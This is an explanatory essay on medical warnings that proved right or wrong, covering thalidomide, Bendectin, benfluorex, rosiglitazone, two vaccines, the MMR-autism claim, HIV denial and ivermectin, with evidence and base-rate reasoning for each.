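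The nerve damage also led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. If a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, it might injure a fetus exposed for up to nine months. Doctors had recently learned that newborns cannot clear some drugs as adults do, and that certain hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinised baby girls. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy. The company offered to put a warning on the label, and Murray argued that so many people used the drug that any problem would already have been noticed. But to notice this problem, doctors would have had to connect a deformed baby with a pill its mother had taken months earlier, and at the time almost none did.

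Kelsey had claimed only that nobody had shown the drug to be safe, and the evidence supported that much. The objections were "really on theoretical grounds", Kelsey said later. Kelsey had not predicted missing arms and legs, and the news from Germany came as a surprise. In the United States the sceptic was the official body, and its challengers were a drug company and the doctors who backed it. A rule of trusting officials would therefore have protected American patients better than a rule of trusting their challengers, which would have favoured approval.

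### How Lenz and McBride found the cause

The first affected child was born in December 1956, to the wife of a Grünenthal employee who had brought home samples. By early 1961 German paediatricians could see an epidemic of phocomelia, a condition in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. Doctors at one clinic saw four cases of limb deformity in the 1950s and then 13 in ten months. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, estimated that severe limb defects had become ten times as common in the city.

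Lenz suspected a single new cause but had trouble identifying it. When he asked one affected family what the mother had taken, they listed ten drugs and left out Contergan. Another paediatrician, Weicker, came close in August 1961, when five of 20 case histories mentioned the drug. He dismissed the link after being told, wrongly, that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no such epidemic. His reasoning was sound given what he had been told, and Kelsey believed that a letter from Grünenthal had given this impression. She recalled that Weicker had also asked American hospitals about similar births, and that only Cincinnati reported any. Merrell, which was based there, had been giving the drug to doctors for trials.

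According to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, Lenz visited the parents of a girl born without arms on 11 November 1961, and the mother mentioned Contergan. Lenz soon found another mother who mentioned it and told Weicker, who rechecked the case histories and found evidence in 34 that the mother had used the drug. Lenz wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November, and the company was withdrawing the drug by the end of the month.

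The Sydney obstetrician William McBride had already reached the same conclusion from three births. He delivered babies with malformed arms on 4 May, 24 May and 8 June 1961, at a hospital with about 4,000 births a year, and found that thalidomide was the only drug all three mothers had received. Pat Sparrow, a midwife there, reportedly suspected the drug first. The hospital stopped using it on 13 June.

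As with felbamate and bone marrow failure, the condition was so rare that a few cases were strong evidence. Suppose that none of the roughly 28,000 babies born at the hospital in the previous seven years had phocomelia. By the rule of three, the normal rate would be at most about 1 in 9,000, so the hospital could expect no more than 0.04 cases among the 380 or so babies born in those five weeks. Three cases would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 50,000 such five-week periods. This is strong evidence of a new cause, but weaker evidence that the cause was thalidomide. If a third of the hospital's patients took the drug, the chance that three unrelated mothers had all taken it would be about 1 in 27. The Australian evidence thus justified stopping a sedative that nobody needed, and Lenz's independent findings made the case against it much stronger.

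McBride had trouble getting help. A professor of pharmacology declined to test the drug on animals, and the London office of Distillers did not receive the warning until 21 November. McBride's letter in *The Lancet*, reproduced on UNSW Embryology's *William McBride* (2016), appeared on 16 December, after Grünenthal had acted. In it, he reported severe malformations in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with a normal rate of about 1.5%, and asked whether readers had seen the same.

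Some experts still doubted the link. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, a leading authority on birth defects, pointed out that some mothers who took thalidomide had healthy babies, and that some mothers of affected babies said they had never taken it. Both objections were reasonable, but the drug did damage only during about two weeks early in pregnancy, and some mixed remedies contained it without naming it on the packet. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that the new type of malformation affected 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg, about 1 in 590, while other malformations had not become more common. Warkany said the real proof came when the epidemic disappeared after the withdrawal.

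Nobody knows how many children the drug affected. UChicago Medicine reports roughly 8,000 infants with missing or malformed limbs worldwide, plus perhaps 5,000 to 7,000 deaths before birth, while *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* cites estimates of more than 10,000 affected children. The FDA found 17 affected children in the United States. Ten of the cases were linked to tablets that Merrell gave to more than 1,000 doctors in its "trials", and the mothers of the other seven had obtained the drug abroad.

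### McBride and Bendectin

McBride became famous and used prize money to found a research institute, Foundation 41, where he set out to show that a pill for morning sickness also deformed babies. Its maker, Merrell Dow, sold it as Debendox in Britain and Australia and as Bendectin in the United States. He had some grounds for suspicion, since women took the pill in early pregnancy and Merrell Dow had succeeded the company that tried to sell thalidomide to Americans.

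In 1982 McBride published an experiment in which pregnant rabbits given hyoscine had deformed young. *'Thalidomide doctor' guilty of medical fraud* (Milliken, 1993) calls hyoscine a component of Debendox, but the FDA's *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety* (1999) does not list it among the ingredients. Hyoscine only resembles an ingredient that Merrell removed from Bendectin, the American version of the pill, in 1976. The experiment would therefore have been indirect evidence about the pill even if McBride had reported it honestly.

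A research assistant resigned after discovering that McBride had changed some of the figures. An inquiry set up by Foundation 41 found scientific fraud in 1988, and in 1993 a medical tribunal upheld four of seven allegations of misrepresenting results and had McBride struck off the medical register. McBride admitted altering the doses and publishing "false and misleading" material, but also blamed a conspiracy of drug companies. Merrell Dow did have an interest in discrediting McBride, who had testified against it in court, but McBride's own admission shows that the offence was real.

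By then Bendectin had been off the market for ten years. Merrell Dow stopped selling it worldwide on 9 June 1983, citing bad publicity and the burden of lawsuits, and the FDA said it had played no part in the decision. The Independent's *Final ignominy for Australian hero of thalidomide scandal* reports that the company won 30 of 32 American court cases.

A popular pregnancy drug will attract such lawsuits whether or not it causes harm. Suppose a quarter of pregnant women take it and 3% of babies have a major birth defect whether or not their mothers took it. In a million births, 7,500 mothers will have taken the drug and had an affected baby by coincidence. Phocomelia was so rare that a handful of cases stood out, but most of the defects blamed on Bendectin were common enough that a comparison group was needed to tell whether the drug caused them.

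McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues, in *Bendectin and birth defects*, combined 27 studies that made such comparisons. They found a relative risk of 0.95 for any malformation, so exposed babies were slightly less likely than others to have one, a difference well within chance. The withdrawal may have done harm. *Maternal safety of the delayed-release doxylamine and pyridoxine combination* notes that US hospital admissions for the most severe form of pregnancy sickness doubled around the time the drug left the market, though the timing alone cannot prove that the withdrawal caused the increase.

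In 1999 the FDA formally concluded that Merrell Dow had not withdrawn Bendectin for safety or effectiveness reasons, which allowed other companies to apply to sell copies. The same two ingredients, doxylamine and vitamin B6, returned to the US market in April 2013 as Diclegis. *Doxylamine-pyridoxine for nausea and vomiting of pregnancy randomized placebo controlled trial* states that the approval relied on one published placebo-controlled trial, which earlier reports had described inconsistently. A critic could therefore reasonably question how well the drug works without claiming that it harms babies.

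The safety question is not fully settled. *Antiemetic use in pregnancy and the risk of major congenital malformations*, a 2018 Canadian study by Bérard, Sheehy and colleagues, linked the combination to more major birth defects. According to Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, the full results from 2019 covered about 45,000 exposed children and showed an increase of roughly 7%, with about twice as much spina bifida. If 3% of babies normally have a major defect, a 7% increase means about two more per 1,000. Women sick enough to need a drug may differ from other pregnant women, so the researchers could not rule out bias. The result is worth investigating, but the danger it suggests is far smaller than the one McBride alleged.

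McBride was right about thalidomide but wrong about a later drug, and the reputation he earned from the first claim made the second sound more credible than it was. His 1961 letter had asked other doctors to check their own patients, and Lenz's cases agreed with it. McBride's own assistant checked the rabbit data behind the later claim and found it unreliable.

### Benfluorex in France

The French company Servier sold benfluorex as Mediator from 1976, for overweight people with diabetes and people with high blood fats. It is chemically related to fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant that companies withdrew in 1997 because it damaged heart valves and raised blood pressure in the lungs. Anyone who knew the chemistry had reason to suspect benfluorex of the same harms. Georges Chiche, a Marseille cardiologist, reported a case of valve disease to the French authorities in 1999, and doctors published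 others from Spain in 2003 and France in 2006. *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?* dates the drug's withdrawal in Italy and Spain to 2004 and 2005. About 300,000 people a year still took it in France.

Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, and colleagues published a series of six patients in 2009, five with high blood pressure in the lungs and one with severe valve disease. *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease* (Frachon, Etienne and colleagues, 2010) included a comparison group. The researchers searched the records of 682 hospital patients with a leaking mitral valve and found 27 whose leak had no known cause. They matched each one with two patients of similar age and the same sex whose leak had a known cause. Nurses who did not know which group a patient belonged to then asked about past medicines.

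Of the 27 patients with an unexplained leak, 19 had taken benfluorex, compared with 3 of the 54 others. The odds of having used the drug were about 40 times as high in the unexplained group. After adjustment for weight, diabetes and use of a related appetite suppressant, they were still 17 times as high, with a wide confidence interval (3.5–83). All three users in the comparison group had started the drug only after their diagnosis, which strengthens the case against it. The study was small and came from a single hospital, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

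France withdrew benfluorex in November 2009. The randomised trial in *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* later confirmed that the drug damages heart valves. New or worse valve leaks appeared in 82 patients on benfluorex and 33 on pioglitazone, an odds ratio of 2.97 (1.91–4.63). Most of these leaks were mild and none caused symptoms, so the trial does not show how often the drug led to serious illness. French estimates of deaths from the drug range from about 500 to 2,000.

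France's social affairs inspectorate concluded in 2011 that regulators should have withdrawn the drug in 1999. In March 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and of negligently causing deaths and injuries, and fined the French medicines agency for acting too slowly. An appeal court added a conviction for fraud in December 2023 and ordered Servier to pay more than €415 million to health insurers. In this case, critics who said that the company had hidden a danger were right.

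### Rosiglitazone

The dispute over the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) had a less definite outcome. In May 2007 Steven Nissen, one of the cardiologists who had questioned rofecoxib in 2001, and the statistician Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis of 42 trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They relied largely on result summaries that the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, had posted online after a legal settlement over another drug. They found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with rosiglitazone than in the control groups (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.03–1.98).

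The raw totals seem to contradict this because they mix the drug's effect with differences between the trials. There were 86 heart attacks among 15,565 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among 12,282 patients in the comparison groups (0.59%). But many trials had put more patients on rosiglitazone than on the comparison treatment, and patients in some trials were at higher risk than those in others. Nissen and Wolski therefore correctly compared patients within each trial and then combined the results. The weakness was the small number of heart attacks, which left the lower end of the confidence interval close to no effect and meant that a different statistical method could make the result non-significant.

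GlaxoSmithKline had given the FDA a similar analysis in 2006. The FDA added a boxed warning in November 2007. In September 2010 it restricted rosiglitazone to patients whose diabetes other drugs could not control. The European Medicines Agency recommended suspending sales the same day.

Much then depended on RECORD, GlaxoSmithKline's trial comparing rosiglitazone with older diabetes drugs in 4,447 patients. It had found no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions. However, patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, and an FDA reviewer who checked the files found heart problems that the investigators had not counted. Singh and Loke add that such a trial can give false reassurance when it analyses patients in their original groups even after they stop taking the drug, because stopping makes the groups more alike.

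Researchers at Duke University independently re-examined the records at the FDA's request and got nearly the same results as the original analysis. The risk of a heart attack was 1.13 times as high on rosiglitazone, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.59. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in November 2013 and the rest in 2015, while the European suspension remained in place.

RECORD did not refute Nissen and Wolski, because its confidence interval included both their 43% increase and no increase. A 2020 *BMJ* analysis by Joshua Wallach and colleagues used data on individual patients and estimated a 17% increase in heart attacks, with a confidence interval from an 8% decrease to a 51% increase. Rosiglitazone clearly raises the risk of heart failure, but the warning about heart attacks, which seemed fairly strong in 2007, remains unproven.

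### Two vaccines and official surveillance

Official monitoring systems helped to find the harm caused by two vaccines, RotaShield and Pandemrix. Both cases are counterexamples to the claim, sometimes made by critics of vaccines, that health authorities never admit a vaccine's harms.

In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. In the trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 given a placebo had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and can block it. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the label mentioned the possible risk and officials watched for it.

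By early July 1999 the US system for spontaneous reports on vaccines had received 15 cases, 12 of them within a week of a dose. About 15 infants would have developed the condition in the week after a dose by chance, given about 1.5 million doses and a normal rate of roughly 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and most of the reports followed the first dose. Early data from patient records also suggested an increase. On 16 July, less than 11 months after licensing, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while it investigated, and the maker withdrew it in October.

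A 2001 case-control study by the CDC's Trudy Murphy and colleagues confirmed the warning. Infants were about 22 times as likely to develop intussusception in the period from 3 to 14 days after the first dose. Because the condition is rare, that meant roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each in more than 60,000 infants before they were licensed.

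In autumn 2009, European countries began using Pandemrix, GlaxoSmithKline's swine flu vaccine. In August 2010, regulators in Sweden and Finland reported that doctors were seeing unusual numbers of vaccinated children with narcolepsy, a lasting disorder that causes sudden attacks of sleep. Finland suspended the vaccine within days. The European Medicines Agency opened a review the same month and in July 2011 advised against using Pandemrix in people under 20 unless no suitable alternative was available. Regulators acted faster than they had on benfluorex, but most people who received Pandemrix had done so in the first winter.

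Publicity could have inflated the association, because parents and doctors who had heard about it would recognise narcolepsy sooner in a vaccinated child. Finnish researchers therefore ended their main count in mid-August 2010, before most of the news coverage. They still found the disorder about 13 times as often in vaccinated people aged 4 to 19 as in unvaccinated ones, which amounted to about one extra case per 16,000 vaccinated. An English study estimated about one per 55,000 doses in children. Scientists have not settled how the vaccine triggers the disease, but studies in several countries have found the link.

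### The cases side by side

In the table, "time to action" runs from the first specific warning unless the entry gives another starting point.

| Product and alleged harm | Who raised the warning | Evidence at the time | Time to action | Did later evidence uphold it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thalidomide: nerve damage | Voss, Frenkel, Florence | Small case series | About 20 months to the move to prescription-only sale in Germany | Yes |
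| Thalidomide: birth defects | McBride, Lenz | Clusters of a very rare deformity | About five months from McBride's suspicion, two weeks from Lenz's letter | Yes |
| Bendectin: birth defects | Parents who sued, McBride | Individual cases, falsified animal data | Maker withdrew it in 1983; no regulator required this | No; one later study found a small increase |
| Benfluorex: heart valve damage | Chiche, later Frachon | Case reports and a known risk from a related drug, then a case-control study | Ten years in France | Yes |
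| Rosiglitazone: heart attacks | Nissen and Wolski | Meta-analysis of 42 trials | Six months to a boxed warning, over three years to restrictions | Unresolved; the heart failure risk is real |
| RotaShield: bowel obstruction | US vaccine surveillance | 15 spontaneous reports, early patient records | Under 11 months from licensing | Yes |
| Pandemrix: narcolepsy | Doctors and regulators in Sweden and Finland | Unusual numbers of cases in children | Days in Finland, 11 months for the EU restriction | Yes |

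## Medical dissent that was wrong

The false claim that Bendectin deformed babies deprived pregnant women of a useful drug for years. Three other false claims reached far more people: that the MMR vaccine causes autism, that HIV does not cause AIDS, and that ivermectin, a drug against parasitic worms, cures COVID-19. Qualified doctors or scientists made all three, and each had some evidence or a serious argument behind it at first.

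### The MMR vaccine and autism

*Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* (Wakefield, Murch and colleagues, 1998) described 12 children with bowel trouble who had lost skills such as speech. In eight of them, parents or doctors linked the first behavioural symptoms to the MMR vaccine. These symptoms appeared on average 6.3 days after the injection. Andrew Wakefield, the senior scientist, suspected that the vaccine inflamed the bowel and that harmful substances then leaked into the blood and reached the brain.

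The idea that MMR could cause autism was not absurd. Britain had stopped using two brands of MMR in 1992 because their mumps component sometimes caused meningitis, and McBride had recognised the danger of thalidomide from only three births. But autism is much more common than phocomelia, and parents often notice its first signs in the second year of life, when British children received the vaccine. If 600,000 children a year were vaccinated and one in 1,000 showed the first signs of autism at some point in that year of life, about 23 children would show them within two weeks of vaccination by coincidence. A specialist clinic that attracted worried families could easily see eight such children.

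Readers could find other weaknesses in the paper itself. *Vaccine Safety* points out that the study did not properly compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. Wakefield and colleagues conceded that families had sought out the clinic, which could have biased the sample. The ages they listed also fit the theory badly. They gave a starting age for both kinds of symptom in five of the eight children, and in three of them the behavioural symptoms came before the bowel symptoms that had supposedly caused them, though parents were less sure when the bowel symptoms began. Wakefield and colleagues admitted, "We did not prove an association". Yet at the press conference to launch the paper, Wakefield called for single vaccines in place of MMR.

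Readers could not know that Richard Barr, a solicitor preparing a lawsuit against the vaccine's makers, had hired Wakefield two years earlier. Some of the children's families also had links to the case. The journalist Brian Deer later found that the legal work earned Wakefield more than £400,000. Wakefield had also applied for a patent on a possible rival measles vaccine. After Deer exposed the legal funding in 2004, ten of the twelve co-authors retracted the paper's interpretation, as *Vaccine Myth-Buster* recounts.

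The Lancet's *Retraction—Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* (2010) withdrew the whole paper after a ruling by the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors. The paper had falsely claimed that the children were "consecutively referred" and that the local ethics committee had approved the investigations. The council struck Andrew Wakefield off the medical register that May. In 2011 the journalist Brian Deer compared the paper with the children's records and found that five of the 12 children it described as "previously normal" had shown earlier signs of developmental problems. Wakefield denied fraud and kept campaigning. In 2016 he directed *Vaxxed*, a film that accused the CDC of a cover-up.

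Wakefield's conduct made the 12 cases worthless as evidence, but it did not show that the vaccine was safe. Researchers had to test that by comparing large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children. Denmark records every child's vaccinations and diagnoses, so Kreesten Madsen and colleagues could follow 537,303 children in a study published in 2002. The relative risk of autism after MMR was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.68–1.24). In 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues published a similar study of 657,461 children born later, of whom 6,517 had an autism diagnosis, and found a relative risk of 0.93 (0.85–1.02). The upper end of that interval is a 2% increase in risk. Since about 1% of the children had a diagnosis, that would be about one extra case for every 5,000 vaccinated.

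Supporters of the claim replied that an average could hide a small group of susceptible children. Hviid and colleagues therefore looked separately at children with an autistic sibling and at those with other risk factors, and found no increase in autism among them either. Other researchers tested the claim that MMR causes a regressive form of autism. If it did, regression should have become more common among autistic children after Britain introduced the vaccine in 1988. *Does Vaccination Increase the Risk of Autism Spectrum Disorder?* cites a 2001 study that found regression in 18.4% of autistic children before the introduction and 15.6% after it. In Yokohama, Japan, where MMR use had ended by 1993, autism diagnoses kept rising among children born afterwards. US officials began to question the consensus again in 2025, although no better study had overturned these results.

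The scare did measurable harm. In England the share of children who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from 91% in 1997–98 to 80% in 2003–04. Stopping measles from spreading requires about 95%. England and Wales had 56 confirmed measles cases in 1998 and 1,370 in 2008. An outbreak around Swansea in 2012–13 produced about 1,200 reported cases, put 88 people in hospital and killed one man. Many of the patients were the right age to have missed the vaccine during the scare. *The contribution of environmental exposure to the etiology of autism spectrum disorder* calls the paper that started the scare possibly the most important cause of falling vaccination across a range of countries. That is plausible for Britain, though coverage had already begun a slight decline before 1998 and fell fastest after 2001, when newspapers took up the story. The paper's effect in other countries is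 harder to measure.

### HIV denial in South Africa

Peter Duesberg, a respected molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 1987 that HIV was harmless. The virus seemed to infect too few immune cells to explain why patients lost so many. Patients also fell ill years after developing antibodies, which usually means the body has an infection under control. Duesberg later blamed AIDS in rich countries on recreational drugs and on zidovudine (AZT), the first HIV drug, and AIDS in Africa on malnutrition and long-known diseases.

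In 1987, it was reasonable to question how HIV destroyed the immune system, because nobody could yet explain it. Critics of AZT were also partly right. Concorde, a large European trial, found in the early 1990s that giving AZT alone to infected people without symptoms did not help them live longer. But that result is about when to start one drug, and isn't evidence about whether HIV causes AIDS.

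If recreational drugs caused AIDS, drug users without HIV should have developed it too. In a Vancouver study of 715 gay men, published in 1993, all 136 AIDS cases occurred among the 365 with HIV, although many of the uninfected men used the same drugs. British men with severe haemophilia provided a cleaner test, since some had caught HIV from contaminated clotting products and others had not. Sarah Darby and colleagues reported in 1995 that the uninfected men died at a steady rate of 8 per 1,000 a year, while the rate among infected men had reached 81 per 1,000 by 1991–92. Also in 1995, researchers showed that HIV multiplies far faster than Duesberg had assumed, which answered much of his argument that it infected too few cells to cause AIDS. From 1996, combinations of drugs that target HIV sharply reduced AIDS deaths.

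The dissidents' argument had therefore failed its main tests by the time Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president, took up their ideas in 1999. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) describes what followed. Mbeki announced that AZT was toxic and that the government would not provide it, then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS at all. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, he also called the drugs a Western attempt to weaken the country. In 2000 he appointed Duesberg to a panel advising on AIDS. The government restricted nevirapine, a drug that prevents mothers from passing HIV to their babies, even though its maker had offered it free. It also held up a $72 million grant for KwaZulu-Natal province. The health minister promoted lemon juice, beetroot and garlic.

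South Africa's government had adopted the dissenters' view as policy, and its challengers were South African doctors and patients who agreed with the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2002 the country's highest court ruled in their favor that the government must make nevirapine available. A chatbot that simply repeated the government's position would have given South Africans deadly advice.

Chigwedere and colleagues estimated avoidable deaths by multiplying each year's AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients who could have received treatment and the share who did. In 2005, for example, 320,000 people died of AIDS. The researchers assumed that treatment could have reached 50% of those who needed it, and it reached 23%, so they counted 27% of the deaths, or 86,400, as avoidable. Their total for 2000 to 2005 was 334,300. They used a similar calculation for nevirapine and estimated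 35,532 avoidable infant infections, assuming that the drug reduced transmission by 47% and could have reached 55% of infected pregnant women by 2005.

The estimate of lives lost depends mainly on how quickly South Africa could have expanded treatment. If maximum treatment coverage is assumed to be 40% instead of 50%, the estimate falls to 226,800, and at 70% it rises to 503,300. Neighbouring Namibia and Botswana reached 71% and 85%, well above 50%, but they had far fewer patients to treat. A "life lost" means a death that treatment would have postponed by an average of 6.7 years, not the loss of a normal lifespan.

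Nicoli Nattrass, an economist at the University of Cape Town, separately estimated how many deaths and infections would have been prevented if the whole country had matched the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* gives Nattrass's result as 343,000 preventable deaths and 171,000 preventable infections between 1999 and 2007. The death toll is close to the Harvard estimate but covers a longer period, so it works out at about 40,000 deaths a year, against Harvard's 56,000. The Western Cape also had better health services than most provinces. The exact number of deaths is uncertain, but both estimates are in the hundreds of thousands.

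Duesberg rejected the estimate, arguing that South Africa's population had kept growing and that few death certificates there listed HIV as the cause. But a population with a high birth rate can grow during an epidemic, and doctors there often recorded tuberculosis or pneumonia as the cause of death without mentioning HIV.

### Ivermectin for COVID-19

In April 2020, Australian researchers reported that ivermectin stopped the COVID-19 virus from multiplying in cells. The drug was cheap and had a long safety record, and doctors had nothing else to give patients at home, so the result deserved a closer look. But Breindel (2026), in *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics*, explains that the concentration that worked in cells was ten to a hundred times higher than approved doses produce in human blood. Pharmacologists published that objection within months.

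The first trials of ivermectin for COVID-19 looked very promising. Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool combined early results and found a relative risk of death of 0.17 (0.08–0.35), a reduction of 83%. In NEJM's *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (January 2021), the infectious disease specialist Paul Sax thought this evidence was stronger than it had ever been for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that had failed against COVID-19, but he still supported the official US advice not to use ivermectin until larger trials reported. None of the trials had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, some had let patients and doctors know who was taking the drug, and disappointing results might have stayed unpublished. Andrew Pavia, another specialist, commented under the post that "a meta-analysis of badly flawed data does not strengthen the data".

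The size of the claimed benefit was another reason for doubt. Dexamethasone, the best-proven treatment at the time, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. Ivermectin was supposedly far better, even though it barely reached an effective level in the blood. Some doctors were much less careful than Sax. Pierre Kory, a critical care physician, told a US Senate committee in December 2020 that people who took ivermectin would not get sick.

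The most influential trial came from Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt, who reported a fall in deaths of more than 90%. Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, obtained the raw data. According to Medical Brief, the data showed that most of the patients who died had died before the trial's stated start date, and one patient was recorded as leaving hospital on 31 June, a date that does not exist. The paper reported four deaths among patients with mild or moderate disease on standard treatment, but the data contained none. The website that hosted the paper withdrew it on 14 July 2021. A month later, Cruciani and colleagues submitted a review that still included the trial because, according to their *Correction*, they did not know the paper had been withdrawn.

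Hill offered to retract the published meta-analysis as soon as the problem came to light, according to NEJM (2022), and reanalysed the trials by quality. In *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington found a relative risk of death of 0.08 in the suspect study and 0.96 (0.56–1.66) in the trials at low risk of bias. Kory's group repeated its analysis without the Egyptian trial and said the results had hardly changed, but *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* found that the group had added data from three other studies without saying so.

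Larger trials then tested the drug properly. In Brazil, *Effect of Early Treatment with Ivermectin among Patients with Covid-19* (2022) gave ivermectin or placebo to 1,358 outpatients at higher risk of severe disease. Of those on ivermectin, 14.7% were hospitalized or needed prolonged emergency care, compared with 16.3% of those on placebo, a relative risk of 0.90 (0.70–1.16). According to Healio's *Ivermectin fails to lower incidence of hospitalization in large COVID-19 study* (2022), the trial recorded more such events than all the outpatient trials in the earlier meta-analyses combined.

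Supporters of ivermectin objected that the dose had been too low. *Effect of Higher-Dose Ivermectin for 6 Days vs Placebo* (Naggie, Boulware and colleagues, 2023) tested a higher dose for twice as long in 1,206 patients, and the ivermectin and placebo groups both took a median of 11 days to recover. The best result for ivermectin came from a British trial, *Ivermectin for COVID-19 in adults in the community (PRINCIPLE)* (Hayward, Yu and colleagues, 2024), in which patients on the drug reported recovering about two days sooner than those on usual care. But the patients knew what they were taking, which can affect how soon people say they feel better, and hospital admissions and deaths did not differ between the groups.

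*The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) has since combined the randomised trials. It included 40 trials and 23,243 people, and found a relative risk of death of 0.94 (0.74–1.20) among hospital patients, according to Critical Care Reviews' *REMAP-CAP ivermectin for COVID-19* (2026). These trials rule out anything like the 83% reduction, but not a small benefit.

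Another common reply, made by readers under Sax's post, was that officials had suppressed ivermectin to protect the vaccines, because US law allows emergency authorisation only when no adequate approved alternative exists. But the FDA authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, even though it had fully approved a COVID-19 treatment, remdesivir, that October.

The harm from ivermectin is harder to count than the harm from HIV denial. US prescriptions rose from about 3,600 a week before the pandemic to more than 88,000 in one week of August 2021, and calls to poison centres increased. The greater danger was that people would rely on the drug instead of a vaccine. Hill said in The Irish Times' *Ivermectin’s Covid-19 failure* (2022) that some people who did so may have died, but nobody has a reliable count of the deaths.

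### What people could have known at the time

In February 1998, a careful reader could have said that 12 selected children gave almost no reason to think MMR was linked to autism, and that parents should keep vaccinating while researchers checked. Nobody had done a large study, so it was too early to rule out a link. It became reasonable to call the claim false in late 2002, when the first Danish study appeared.

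Duesberg's theory was already unlikely in 1987, because people who did not use drugs had developed AIDS after blood transfusions, but researchers still needed to address the gaps in their account of how HIV caused AIDS. The theory was plainly false by 1995, four years before Mbeki acted on it.

Suppose a reader in January 2021 gave ivermectin a 5% chance of saving lives, because so little of it reached the blood, and thought small, poorly controlled trials were about four times as likely to look this good if it worked than if it didn't. That likelihood ratio of four raises the probability to about 17%. This was enough to justify a large trial but not widespread prescribing, which is close to what Sax concluded. No evidence then available could have supported Kory's certainty, so readers could reject it without waiting for the trial results.

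### When investigating a false claim is worthwhile

People who raise such claims often say that they are only asking questions, and that science benefits even when the answer is no. They have a good point. The Danish studies gave parents far better evidence of MMR's safety than they had in 1998. Dexamethasone was another cheap old drug that some doctors doubted would help against COVID-19, and a large trial showed that it saved lives. A rule against testing unlikely treatments would have prevented this discovery. Breindel, who is highly critical of how people promoted ivermectin, argues that journals should publish early findings alongside the known objections rather than suppress them.

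The defence justifies investigating a dissenting claim, but not acting as if the investigation had already confirmed it. Mbeki wrote to world leaders in April 2000 to defend the dissidents' right to a hearing. South Africa could have given them a hearing while also providing nevirapine. On the assumptions Chigwedere and colleagues used for 2005, about 1,300 more babies were infected with HIV for each month without the drug. Wakefield could likewise have asked for a cohort study without advising parents to avoid the combined vaccine.

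The case for testing a dissenting claim weakens as evidence against it accumulates. Another trial uses money and patients that could test something more promising, and Hayward and colleagues concluded that further ivermectin trials in vaccinated outpatients were not warranted. A new study of a refuted claim needs a reason to expect a different result, such as a group of patients that earlier studies left out or an untested dose, as in the higher-dose ivermectin trial. There was no such reason in 2000 to test Duesberg's theory by withholding HIV drugs from a comparison group, and doing so would have killed people.

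## How often a warning turns out to be right

Widukind Lenz and Irène Frachon are well known because they were right about thalidomide and benfluorex. Many other doctors have published letters about a harm they suspected a drug of causing and turned out to be wrong, and hardly anyone remembers them. We therefore can't use famous warnings to estimate how often warnings are right. Suppose doctors publish 1,000 new suspicions about drugs in a decade and 100 of them are right. Ten of the correct ones become famous, along with two of the wrong ones, such as the claim about Bendectin. Someone who knows only the famous cases will think that ten warnings in twelve are right, when the real figure is one in ten.

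Well-known false claims are a poor sample too. People remember the MMR scare and HIV denial because they did so much damage, but most mistaken warnings probably fade without hurting many people.

Careful research can mislead readers in the same way. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, traced how doctors had discovered 18 important side effects. The first alert was almost always an anecdotal report, an account of one or a few patients. Venning started from side effects that had already proved real, so the 18 cases contain no false alarms and can't show how often anecdotal reports are right. A base rate requires a list of warnings that someone drew up before knowing how they would turn out.

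### Counting back from withdrawals

The largest count of drug withdrawals also works backward from the outcome. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, textbooks and journals for products withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 because of side effects. For 330 of the 462 products (71%), the best evidence before the withdrawal was case reports, a category that included some small comparative studies. This share fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 64% for those launched in the 1990s and 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the last group contains only 26 products.

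The 71% is the share of withdrawals that relied on case reports. A list of withdrawn products can't show how often case reports were right, because it leaves out every drug still on sale.

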